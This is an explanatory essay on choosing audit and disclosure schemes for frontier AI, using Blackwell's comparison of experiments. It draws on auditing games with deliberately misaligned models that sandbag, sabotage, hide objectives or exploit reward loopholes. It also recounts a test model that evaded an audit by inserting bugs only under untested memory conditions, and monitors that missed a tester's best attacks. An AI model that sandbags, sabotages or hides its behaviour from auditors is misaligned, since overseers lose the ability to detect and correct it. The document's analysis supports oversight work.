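# Choosing audit and disclosure regimes for frontier AI when no scheme is the most informative

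## What it means to compare disclosure regimes by the information they give

A disclosure regime for frontier AI is the set of rules that determines what developers of the most capable AI systems must tell outsiders, who may read it and who checks it. A scheme is a single arrangement within the regime, such as a yearly audit or a duty to report accidents. A government that wants to know whether a new model is dangerous has many schemes to choose from and cannot run all of them on every model. It can compare them by information alone, meaning how much each would help it act well, leaving aside cost. Statisticians have had an exact method for such comparisons since the early 1950s, but it leaves many pairs of schemes unranked.

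### Who holds the information

Which systems count as "frontier" changes as the best systems improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system that is at most a year behind the best systems of the day on a wide range of capability tests. It defines frontier developers as the companies that train such systems from scratch or significantly extend what existing ones can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a practical reason to avoid such thresholds. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which a limit on training compute does not account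 for.

Most of the facts a regulator would like to have exist only inside frontier AI companies, including how they trained a model, what it did in testing and how their own staff use it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an information deficit between industry and government. As an example of its consequences, they cite early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models that today's chatbots run on.

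Testing the products on sale supplies only part of the missing information, because companies also use models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company says its staff used widely during the later stages of development. An internal model may write code used to train its successor, and outsiders have no product to test.

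A disclosure regime should not require companies to publish everything, because some information should stay secret. Details of how an attacker might use a model to build a biological weapon would help attackers, and a full description of a company's safeguards would help people get around them. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues think that most of these concerns can be dealt with by publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive detail to regulators or trusted third parties. Publication also requires readers to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Closer access can also reveal things that no publication would have contained. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher from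 the evaluation group METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Regulators also face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave the public exposed. Better information eases this dilemma only if it is relevant to the choice the regulator faces.

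### The main kinds of scheme

Some schemes consist of documents that the developer writes and publishes. A safety framework sets out how a company plans to evaluate, monitor and control its most advanced models. It usually commits the company to stronger safeguards if a model reaches some level of dangerous capability. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model report, which companies often call a model card or system card, describes how the developer trained and tested a particular model and lists the model's known limitations.

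An incident report records a case in which the development or use of AI caused harm. Kolt and colleagues propose a version that also covers near misses. Incident reporting is still weak in practice. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

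Other schemes use outside examiners. In a third-party audit, independent experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety claims and to judge its systems and practices against a standard. In government testing, officials examine the model, often before release, as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. Brundage and colleagues report that such tests have found safety problems that developers addressed before release.

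Two more kinds of disclosure reach the authorities but not the public. A confidential filing is a report that a regulator receives and keeps private, such as the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use that a California law requires. A whistleblower channel lets employees report concerns to the authorities with legal protection against retaliation.

These schemes provide information about different things. A framework mostly describes what a company intends to do, while an incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. An audit may examine one company's practices in depth at one moment, and a whistleblower may report something no auditor thought to check. It is therefore hard to say that one scheme gives "more" information than another in the ordinary sense of the word, but statistics and economics define the comparison more precisely.

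### Two medical tests

When a doctor tests a patient for a disease, the state is the fact the doctor doesn't know, whether the patient is ill or healthy. The signal is the test result, here either a flag or a clean result. Statisticians describe a test by how often it gives each signal in each state, and they call that description an experiment. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes it as a table with one row for each state and one column for each signal, in which every row adds up to one.

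Suppose we want to know which of two medical tests is better (the numbers here are invented). The sensitive test flags 95% of ill patients but also 30% of healthy ones. The strict test flags 60% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones.

The value of a test depends on what the doctor is deciding. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, defines a decision problem as a set of possible actions and a payoff for each action in each state. The value of a signal, such as a test result, is the difference between the doctor's best expected payoff with it and without it. This value is never below zero for a free test, because the doctor can always ignore the result. It can be zero even when the test changes what the doctor believes, if the new belief doesn't change what the doctor does.

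Take a thousand patients, of whom 100 are ill, and let each ill patient who goes untreated count as 50 units of harm. In one decision problem the treatment is a cheap tablet, and giving it to a healthy person does 1 unit of harm. In the other it is a risky operation, and an unnecessary one does 50 units, as much as a missed case. Treating an ill patient does no harm in either problem. The doctor knows all these figures and picks the best policy for each test:

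| Total harm per thousand patients | No test | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tablet | 900 | 520 | 900 |
| Risky operation | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,900 |

Without a test, the doctor gives everyone the tablet, including 900 healthy people who don't need it (900 units). With the sensitive test, the doctor treats only the patients it flags, which leaves 5 ill people untreated (250 units) and gives 270 healthy people a needless tablet (270 units). The strict test doesn't help, because it misses 40 ill people and leaving them untreated would do 2,000 units of harm, so the doctor still gives everyone the tablet.

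When the treatment is the operation, the ranking of the two tests reverses. The sensitive test flags 365 people, of whom 270 are healthy, and no sensible surgeon would operate on the strength of that result. The strict test flags 78 people, of whom 60 are ill, and operating on all 78 reduces the harm from 5,000 units to 2,900.

So each test is valuable in one problem and worthless in the other. The disease, the patients and the tests are the same in every row of the table, and only the harm done by an unnecessary treatment differs. A regulator can easily be in the same position. After a false alarm, sending a developer a few more questions does much less harm than blocking the release of a safe model. The scheme that best helps a regulator decide when to ask more questions may therefore do little to help it decide when to block a release.

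### Rankings with gaps

Sometimes one test is at least as good as another in every decision problem. If a clerk copies out the results of the sensitive test and gets one in ten wrong at random, whatever the patient's condition, the copied results flag 86% of ill patients and 34% of healthy ones. No doctor has reason to prefer the copy, because anyone with the original results could reproduce the copy's quality by reversing one result in ten at random.

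Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. If one test is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. But it can leave some pairs of tests unranked. Similarly, someone who refuses to trade pay against free time will prefer a job with higher pay and shorter hours to another job, but can't rank the two if the first has higher pay and longer hours.

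The sensitive test and the strict test cannot be ranked because each does better than the other in some decision problems. This is different from a tie, where each test is at least as good as the other in every decision problem. For example, a paper strip that turns blue for illness and one that turns red are equally good if they have the same error rates, so a hospital can buy the cheaper one without losing anything. But if the hospital treated the sensitive and strict tests as tied and chose by tossing a coin, it could end up with a test that is useless for the treatment it offers.

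If two tests are equally good, making one slightly more accurate makes it the better test, but a small improvement may not settle the choice between two tests that cannot be ranked. If the sensitive test flags 96% of ill patients instead of 95%, it still cannot be ranked against the strict test, which remains the only useful one for the surgeon. A government that cannot rank two schemes should therefore look more closely at its own decisions rather than treat the choice with indifference.

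### Blackwell's comparison

The ranking in these examples is the Blackwell order, named after the statistician David Blackwell. One experiment ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as useful for every decision problem. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that this must hold for decision makers with any prior beliefs and any loss function. This is a demanding requirement, and Liang warns students that in general it is not possible to order signals this way.

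Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credited the definition to H. F. Bohnenblust, L. S. Shapley and S. Sherman, who had passed it on to him privately. He linked it to whether one experiment is a noisier version of the other, as the clerk's copy is of the original results. An analyst can check this without going through every possible decision. Blackwell proved that a noisier version can never be the more useful one. He proved the converse only for problems with two states, such as ill and healthy, and wrote that the general case was unsolved. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction, and noted that with two states the comparison can be made entirely in terms of the two kinds of error, which for the doctor are false alarms and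 missed cases.

The 1951 paper already contains an example in which two options cannot be ranked. A statistician knows how common each of two traits is in a population and wants to find out whether the traits occur independently or are associated to one specific degree. The statistician can sample from any of four groups: people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait, and people without that. Blackwell showed that if people with the first trait are the rarest group, sampling from them is the most informative option and sampling from people without that trait is the least informative. The two options based on the second trait cannot be ranked against each other except in special cases. The statistician can still choose the best option, because sampling from the rarest group is more informative than either of them, whatever the results will be used for.

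Little published work applies Blackwell's order directly to AI disclosure. Audits, reports and filings differ in so many ways that governments may well find that no scheme is best for every decision, and that several are each best for some. If so, does the ranking that remains still help a government choose?

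## Describing an audit or reporting scheme as an experiment

To compare two schemes, a regulator first has to describe each as an experiment, using the same kind of table as for the medical tests. A hospital can fill in such a table by trying the test on patients whose condition it already knows. Regulators have no set of frontier models that everyone agrees are dangerous or safe, so most of the work is choosing the states that form the rows and finding numbers to fill them.

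### Which states to list

Two states, "safe" and "dangerous", are the simplest choice. But models can be dangerous in different ways, and an audit that is good at finding one problem may be poor at finding another. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Mythos Preview model, lists six ways a model working inside the company could cause serious harm by its own actions. For example, it might deliberately do poor safety research, hide backdoors in code or poison the training data of later models. The list leaves out intentional misuse by people, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need at least one more state.

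Anthropic also distinguishes models that would misbehave across many situations from models that would do so only under narrow conditions. It thinks its audits provide less evidence about narrow misbehaviour, since an auditor may never find the conditions that trigger it. A regulator should give the two kinds of model separate rows, because an audit is likely to flag them at different rates.

An experiment with automated auditors shows how much can depend on this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and set an AI agent to work out what was wrong with each. In one arrangement the agent could only chat with the model. In another it could also read records of conversations that Petri, an automated testing tool, had held with the same model. Two of the behaviours were withholding information when users might harm animals,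 and agreeing with users who were wrong. The agent identified them in these shares of its attempts:

| Planted behaviour | Chat only | Chat and Petri records |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 94% | 58% |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 27% | 64% |
| All 14 behaviours together | 35.5% | 30.9% |

On the bottom row, the agent does better with chat alone. But a regulator mainly concerned about models that agree with everything would want the Petri records, which more than double the agent's success on that behaviour.

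The single figure for a merged state also depends on how common each flaw is. Suppose only the first two behaviours exist. If three quarters of flawed models are animal-protecting, chat alone finds 77% of flawed models and the version with Petri records finds 59%. If three quarters are agreeable, chat alone finds 43% and the version with Petri records finds about 63%. The method that finds more flawed models changes, even though the agent's performance on each behaviour is the same in both cases.

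In general, if one scheme dominates another on a long list of states, it still does after the regulator merges some of them, because the same added noise that turned the first table into the second also turns the first table's averages into the second's. The reverse doesn't hold, so a ranking based on a short list of states can disappear when someone lists the failure modes separately.

Each state added to the list needs its own estimates, and a very long list leaves fewer pairs of schemes comparable. A reasonable compromise is to split a state if the regulator would respond differently to its parts, or if some scheme is much better at detecting one part than another.

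The list should also have a row for flaws that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists eight routes to catastrophic harm and has a separate term for harm by any other route. The company argues that this remaining risk is low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about that report, finds the argument unsatisfying, because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of other routes.

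### Signals, recipients and dates

Each column of the table is something a scheme might report. An audit may end in a flag, a clean result, a probability of danger, or no result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had to drop some of their data from *Audit tools of the trade* because an AI auditor's requests kept triggering its provider's cybersecurity filter. If failures like this are more common with some kinds of model than others, "no result" needs its own column.

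Under an incident-reporting duty, the absence of reports is also evidence about whether a model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous flaw has a 50% chance of causing an incident within a year, that staff notice 60% of such incidents, and that the company reports 70% of those they notice. The chance of a report is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. In most years the regulator would hear nothing about a dangerous model, so a year without reports is weak evidence of safety.

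Some documents provide even less information. A company might publish much the same safety framework whether or not its current model is dangerous. A signal that is equally probable in every state gives no information about the state. The framework may still help show whether the company keeps its commitments, but that question has a different list of states.

The table doesn't show who receives the signal or when, so the regulator needs to record both beside it. An auditor might give the developer its full findings, the regulator a summary and the public one sentence. These are three different experiments, and a regulator should judge the scheme by the one whose signal it will receive. The date determines which decisions the signal can affect. An incident report that arrives six months after a model's release may help a regulator decide whether to withdraw the model, but it is too late to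 inform the decision to release it.

### The running example

The rest of the analysis uses two imaginary schemes for a regulator who must decide whether to hold back a new model or let the developer release it. The numbers are illustrative. A model is dangerous with probability 0.1. The broad screen is a set of quick tests that flags most dangerous models but also flags many safe ones. The deep audit is a slower investigation that rarely flags a safe model but misses half of the dangerous ones.

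| | Flags a dangerous model | Flags a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | 90% | 40% |
| Deep audit | 50% | 5% |

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The broad screen flags 90 of these and 360 safe models, so a model it flags has a 20% chance of being dangerous and a model it clears has a 1.8% chance. The deep audit flags 50 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so a model it flags has a 53% chance of being dangerous and a model it clears has a 5.5% chance.

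Holding back a safe model incurs a loss of 1, and releasing a dangerous one incurs a loss of L. Correct decisions incur no loss. The regulator minimizes its expected loss by holding back a model whenever L times the probability that it is dangerous exceeds the probability that it is safe. L has no fixed value here because governments may reasonably disagree about it. L and the starting probability of 0.1 are part of the regulator's decision problem, and changing them does not affect either scheme's error rates.

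The example puts all failure modes into one "dangerous" state to keep the arithmetic short. A real regulator would need a separate row for each one, for the reasons above.

### Estimating error rates with auditing games

Since nobody has a supply of frontier models with known natural flaws, researchers make flawed models on purpose. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues set the pattern in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where they trained a model to exploit loopholes in its reward system and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the objective.

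How often auditors find planted flaws gives an idea of the detection rate, but the safe row of the table also requires tests on healthy models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three benign models, and gave some of the benign ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The other team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train the models, since training on a correct answer may bring out a hidden ability.

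Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results.

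| Game | Flawed models caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training access | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training access | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human and automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In each phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models, but a different one each time. Without training access, they caught a model that underperformed only on hacking challenges. They missed one that underperformed on many tasks by imitating a weaker model, and reported that it was the only one of the five models fit for release. With training access, they caught this second model but withdrew their suspicion of the first, partly because they ran out of time to test it on the relevant task. A regulator that recorded only "one of two" for each phase would not know which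 flaws each method could find.

The saboteur game shows why the recipient matters. The automated auditor's overall summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of results hid it. The human researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A regulator who received only the automated summary would have had a much worse experiment than the researcher, even though both relied on the same tests.

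These games are far too small to give reliable probabilities. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from one auditing team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. An audit that catches only 40% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 6% of the time, and one that flags 70% of benign models would clear two out of two 9% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an audit's false-alarm rate is below 5%, the figure for the imaginary deep audit, researchers would have to run it on 59 benign models without a false alarm.

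Automated auditors make larger samples possible. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools. Its success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated varied fragments of text for the model to continue. But all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure the false-alarm rate. It also counts a run as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, which is more lenient than a regulator could be.

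Where researchers can simulate a flaw, they can easily measure both kinds of error. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for a narrower kind of audit, which checks whether a model has an advantage on the public version of a benchmark. In simulations with a ten-point advantage, the audit's full decision rule flagged 5% of cases on one benchmark and 11% on another. With no advantage, it flagged at most 0.4%. A looser rule flagged the same ten-point advantage in 96% and 100% of cases. Because error rates depend heavily on the standard of proof, changing that standard makes the audit a different experiment.

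### What audit reports leave out

Even if a regulator had good error rates for several types of audit, it couldn't use them without knowing which type produced a given report. An audit with two weeks and full access needs a different set of error rates from one with two days and access only through a chat window.

Published reports often omit these facts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. Only 7 described the auditors' resources, such as access, computing power or time. Only 3 covered how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly discussed people hired to provide human comparison scores. None listed the changes to the system that would make the findings out of date, so a reader could not tell whether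 the results still applied after further training.

The survey scored only what the reports disclosed, not how well the evaluators had done their work. A good audit with a poor report is still a problem for a regulator, who cannot tell it from a bad audit.

Rules rarely require reports to include the missing facts. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, 2 called for reports to describe the auditors' access and resources, and 8 called for information about the integrity of the process. They propose a standard "audit card" that would state who the auditors were, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the result. A regulator building a table could use the card to tell which error rates apply. These surveys predate the newest laws, but readers still need the same facts.

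### Carrying ranges instead of single numbers

Even a large, well-documented auditing game may give the wrong numbers, because planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and the direction of the error is unclear. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrow training may leave traces that make a flaw easier to find than one that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to sandbag might be harder to catch than models that do so by accident, but also easier to restore to full performance. A model with a natural flaw might also be able to notice tests and behave well during them.

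How researchers plant a flaw can affect an audit's result as much as the flaw itself. In AuditBench, the easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on average with the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received stronger training against confessing.

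The auditor's set-up also adds uncertainty. Slater and colleagues used an AI auditor to measure how readily coding models cheat on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. For one pairing of auditor and model, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the model's behaviour on a related benchmark. A regulator that flagged every model scoring above 5 would have flagged this one only when the auditor had those records.

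Flaws outside the tested range are even harder to allow for. Anthropic has run four exercises to test parts of its own auditing process on deliberately misaligned models. The earlier ones mostly went well, though in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* an automated agent found only seven of ten planted behaviours. In the latest exercise, the audit completely missed the misaligned model. That model inserted bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, a condition the audit never created. Anthropic reports that its separate monitoring system detected the harmful behaviour.

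The current version of that monitoring system flagged all of a set of artificial transcripts of dangerous behaviour, but almost none of the attacks in which an outside tester from METR used their best strategy. An average detection rate would therefore depend on how often a real model used that strategy.

A regulator can deal with this by entering a range in each cell and repeating its calculations at the ends of the ranges. Suppose it believes only that the deep audit flags between 30% and 70% of dangerous models and between 2% and 10% of safe ones. A flagged model has a 25% chance of being dangerous if the rates are 30% and 10%, and an 80% chance if they are 70% and 2%. If L is 2, the regulator should release a flagged model in the first case and hold it in the second. It needs a better estimate of the error rates before it can rely on the audit for this decision.

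No test can establish a range for how often a scheme flags models with flaws that nobody has listed. A cautious regulator can assume that the scheme flags these models no more often than it flags safe ones, which is 5% of the time for the deep audit.

Error rates for different schemes often move together, since a model that conceals its flaws well will probably evade both the broad screen and the deep audit. Writing out several complete sets of tables, such as one for flaws that are easy to find and one for well-hidden flaws, is therefore safer than varying each number separately. If one scheme ranks above another in every set, the regulator can trust the ranking without knowing which set is true. If it ranks higher in only some sets, the regulator doesn't yet know whether the two can be ranked, and more testing might settle the question. More testing would not help if the error rates were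 already known and the two schemes still could not be ranked.

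## Testing whether one scheme dominates another

A regulator who has a table for each scheme can use Blackwell's theorem to test whether one dominates another. The theorem relates the usefulness of an experiment to what an analyst can calculate from the tables alone.

### Blackwell's theorem

Take two experiments, A and B, with the same list of states. By Blackwell's theorem, the following conditions are equivalent, so if one of them is true then all of them are:

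1. Garbling: some rule turns A's signals into B's signals, possibly with an element of chance, and reproduces B's table in every state. The rule can use A's signal but not the state itself.
2. Value: in every decision problem, and for any starting beliefs, a decision maker can do at least as well with A as with B.
3. Spread: for any starting beliefs, the beliefs that people hold after seeing A's signal are at least as spread out as those they hold after seeing B's, around the same average.

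The garbling rule is a table too, with a row for each of A's signals and a column for each of B's. Let M(s, t) be the probability of reporting signal t after seeing signal s. Each row of M adds up to one, and for every state and every signal t,

B(t | state) = Σₛ A(s | state) × M(s, t).

Suppose a developer publishes a summary of the deep audit from the running example. The summary applies a garbling rule that changes each flag to a clean result with probability 0.2 and leaves clean results unchanged. The audit flags 50% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, so the summary flags 40% and 4%.

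By the theorem, the full audit must then be at least as valuable as the summary whatever the regulator's loss L from releasing a dangerous model. These are the expected losses per 1,000 models when the regulator chooses the best policy in each case:

| | No information | Summary | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| L = 5 | 500 | 336 | 295 |
| L = 15 | 900 | 900 | 795 |

If L is 0.5, the regulator releases every model whatever it learns, so neither source helps. If L is 15, only the full audit helps. Too many of the models that the summary clears are dangerous, so the regulator would hold back every model with or without the summary.

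The spread condition also holds. After the full audit, the chance of danger is 53% for a flagged model and 5.5% for a cleared one. Out of 1,000 models, the summary flags 76 and clears 924. The chance of danger is still 53% for a flagged model, but it rises to 6.5% for a cleared one because the cleared group now includes 19 models whose flags the summary dropped. The average chance is 10% in both cases, but the chances are less spread out around that average after the summary.

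Formally, A's beliefs are at least as spread out as B's if every convex function of the belief has at least as high an average under A as under B. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Each action's expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability of danger. The best available payoff follows whichever line is highest, so it is convex, and more spread-out beliefs never lower its average.

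### Why the conditions are equivalent

One half of the proof shows that a scheme is at least as valuable as any garbling of it. A regulator with the full audit can discard one flag in five at random and then follow the policy it would have used with the summary. It will take the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, so its best policy with the full audit does at least as well as its best policy with the summary. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2023) describes the general version, in which the decision-maker draws a fictitious signal from B using the garbling rule and then acts on it. The argument holds in each state separately, so the regulator's starting beliefs don't matter.

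The other half shows that if no garbling rule turns A into B, then B is better than A in some decision problem. The tables that can be produced by garbling A into B's signals form a convex set, because a mixture of two garbling rules is itself a garbling rule. B's table lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is then a choice of weights, one for each cell of the table, that gives B a higher weighted total than any table in the set.

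Those weights can serve as payoffs in a decision problem with one action for each of B's signals and equally likely states. The weight in each cell is the payoff of that action in that state. Someone with B can take the action that matches the signal and earn, on average, B's total divided by the number of states. Someone with A must choose among the same actions using A's signals, and any way of doing so is a garbling rule, so they earn less on average.

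Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives an example of such a decision problem for monitoring an AI agent. The agent may work honestly, exploit loopholes in how its work is scored, or conceal what it is doing, and each is equally likely. Two monitors each give a high or low reading:

| | Honest | Exploits loopholes | Conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A reads high | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Monitor B reads high | 50% | 60% | 27% |

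Monitor A does not dominate monitor B, even though its readings differ more between any two of the states and it would dominate if only those two were possible. Suppose the agent's supervisor can either let the agent continue, which is worth 2 if it is honest and 0 otherwise, or restrict it, which is worth 1 if it is misbehaving and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of misbehaviour push monitor A's reading in opposite directions, so the chance that the agent is honest is one third whether the reading is high or low. Monitor A is therefore useless for this decision, and the supervisor's expected value is 0.67. Monitor B gives a little information about honesty, which raises the expected value to 0.71.

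A regulator therefore has to test for dominance with all its states at once, because testing two states at a time can give the wrong answer. Taking more readings doesn't remove the problem. Liu proved that no number of independent readings from monitor A dominates the same number from monitor B.

### Running the test

An analyst can look for a garbling rule with a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the entries of M. They must not be negative, each row must add up to one, and the rule must reproduce B's table exactly. With ten signals per scheme and eight states, the program has 100 unknowns and 90 equations, and an ordinary computer can solve it almost instantly.

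If no garbling rule exists, the solver can supply the weights from the second half of the proof. These weights describe a decision in which B is better than A, and the regulator can consider whether it might ever face a similar one. The program treats even a tiny mismatch as a failure, but analysts can also measure how closely one scheme can be made to match another.

When there are only two states, a graph is enough to test dominance. It plots the share of dangerous models flagged against the share of safe models flagged. For a scheme with two signals, the curve is made of two straight lines, one from the origin to the scheme's point and one from there to the top right corner, where the regulator holds back every model. The regulator can reach any point on the curve by sometimes ignoring the signal at random. One scheme dominates another if its curve is never below the other's.

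The full audit's curve passes through 5% false alarms and 50% detection. The summary's point, at 4% and 40%, lies on the line from the origin to that point, so the summary's curve never rises above the audit's. To reach 5% false alarms with the summary, the regulator would have to hold back a random 1% or so of the models it would otherwise clear, and it would still catch only 41% of dangerous models.

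A special case of a theorem of Liu's gives an even quicker check when there are two states and two signals. Each signal has a ratio, which is its probability when the model is dangerous divided by its probability when the model is safe. A dominates B if both of B's ratios lie between A's or equal them. The audit's ratios are 10 for a flag and 0.53 for a clean result, and the summary's are 10 and 0.63, so the audit dominates the summary.

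The test can also allow for delay, which matters because a thorough audit may report long after a quick one. Renou and Venel consider someone who makes the same decision twice and cares equally about both occasions. A slow source reveals nothing before the first decision and the full truth before the second. A quick source gives the right answer 7 times out of 12 before the first decision and adds nothing later.

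They treat the slow source as a single experiment that reveals the truth half the time and nothing the other half. By guessing when it reveals nothing, someone could turn it into a source that is right 75% of the time. The quick source is right only 58% of the time, so the slow source dominates it for every decision of this kind. The slow source would not dominate a quick source that was right 80% of the time.

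### When the developer chooses what to drop

The summary is a garbling because its omissions are random. Deliberate omissions also produce a garbling if they depend only on what the full report contains. If a developer deleted every embarrassing finding from an audit, the result would be a garbling, because anyone with the full report could delete the same findings.

A staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a small example of dominance. METR (2026) found that the company's summary counted one missing answer as a negative one, which merged two different signals. Someone with the original answers could merge the signals the same way, but someone with only the summary couldn't separate them. The original answers therefore dominate the summary.

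The guarantee fails when the developer uses knowledge that isn't in the audit. Suppose it has learned from its own tests which models are dangerous and uses this knowledge to decide which flags to drop. A regulator with the full audit couldn't copy that procedure, because it doesn't know which models are dangerous. The effect depends on which flags the developer drops (all figures are illustrative):

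| Version | Flags a dangerous model | Flags a safe model | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| Drops 20% of all flags at random | 40% | 4% | 53% | 6.5% |
| Drops 40% of correct flags | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Drops 40% of false alarms | 50% | 3% | 65% | 5.4% |

If the developer drops only false alarms, its summary dominates the full audit, because the summary contains some of the developer's private knowledge. If it drops only correct flags, the full audit still dominates, because random noise could have produced the summary's error rates by keeping 58% of the audit's flags and adding a flag to 2% of its clean results. A regulator therefore can't assume that a longer report is better than an edited one when the editor knew more than the auditor, and has to test the table that results from the editing.

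A regulator may not know how the developer chose what to drop. Suppose L is 13 and the regulator believes the omissions were random, but the developer actually dropped correct flags. The regulator would release the models the summary cleared, expecting 60 dangerous ones in every 1,000 models. There would be 70, and holding back every model would have been the better policy.

An auditor can reduce this problem by telling readers whether the omissions mattered, as METR's agreements with developers have allowed it to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic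 said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such notices don't restore the missing evidence, but readers can learn from them how far the public report differs from the one the auditors would have written.

### Reports that form ordered pairs

Some AI oversight schemes do dominate others. For example, a full report dominates a redacted one if the redactor relied only on the full report's contents. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies and auditors publish summaries or redacted versions while giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator with the full report would then need the public version only to learn what the public knows.

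Two sources together dominate either one alone, because the decision maker can ignore one of them. Liang illustrates this with a test that correctly identifies which of two states holds 75% of the time. Running the test twice independently dominates running it once. But if the states are equally likely and the decision maker only wants to guess the right one, the second run doesn't help, because the best guess is right 75% of the time with either one run or two. So even when one scheme dominates another, it may not be worth paying more for.

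Less noise also makes an audit more informative if the noise affects every state in the same way, as the clerk's copying errors did in the medical example. Liu shows that an audit that misrecords 5% of results dominates one that measures the same underlying quality but misrecords 15%. This would not follow if dangerous models were better than safe ones at misleading one of the auditors.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a reader can gain from the larger member of such a pair. In reviewing the report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For its review of the February risk report, METR also had evidence that wasn't in the report, including its own evaluations of the model. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low,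 but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

In October, extra evidence had the opposite effect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. A reader of the public report could have reached the same conclusion while placing too much trust in the monitoring. That mistake would matter to a regulator deciding whether to allow a more capable model under the same safeguards.

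Under the spread condition, extra information leaves the average belief unchanged, so a reader who understands how a company chooses its redactions should expect that the hidden material might change some decisions, but not that it will shift their beliefs in a particular direction. The October review therefore does not imply that withheld evidence is usually bad news.

### Access and the ability to use it

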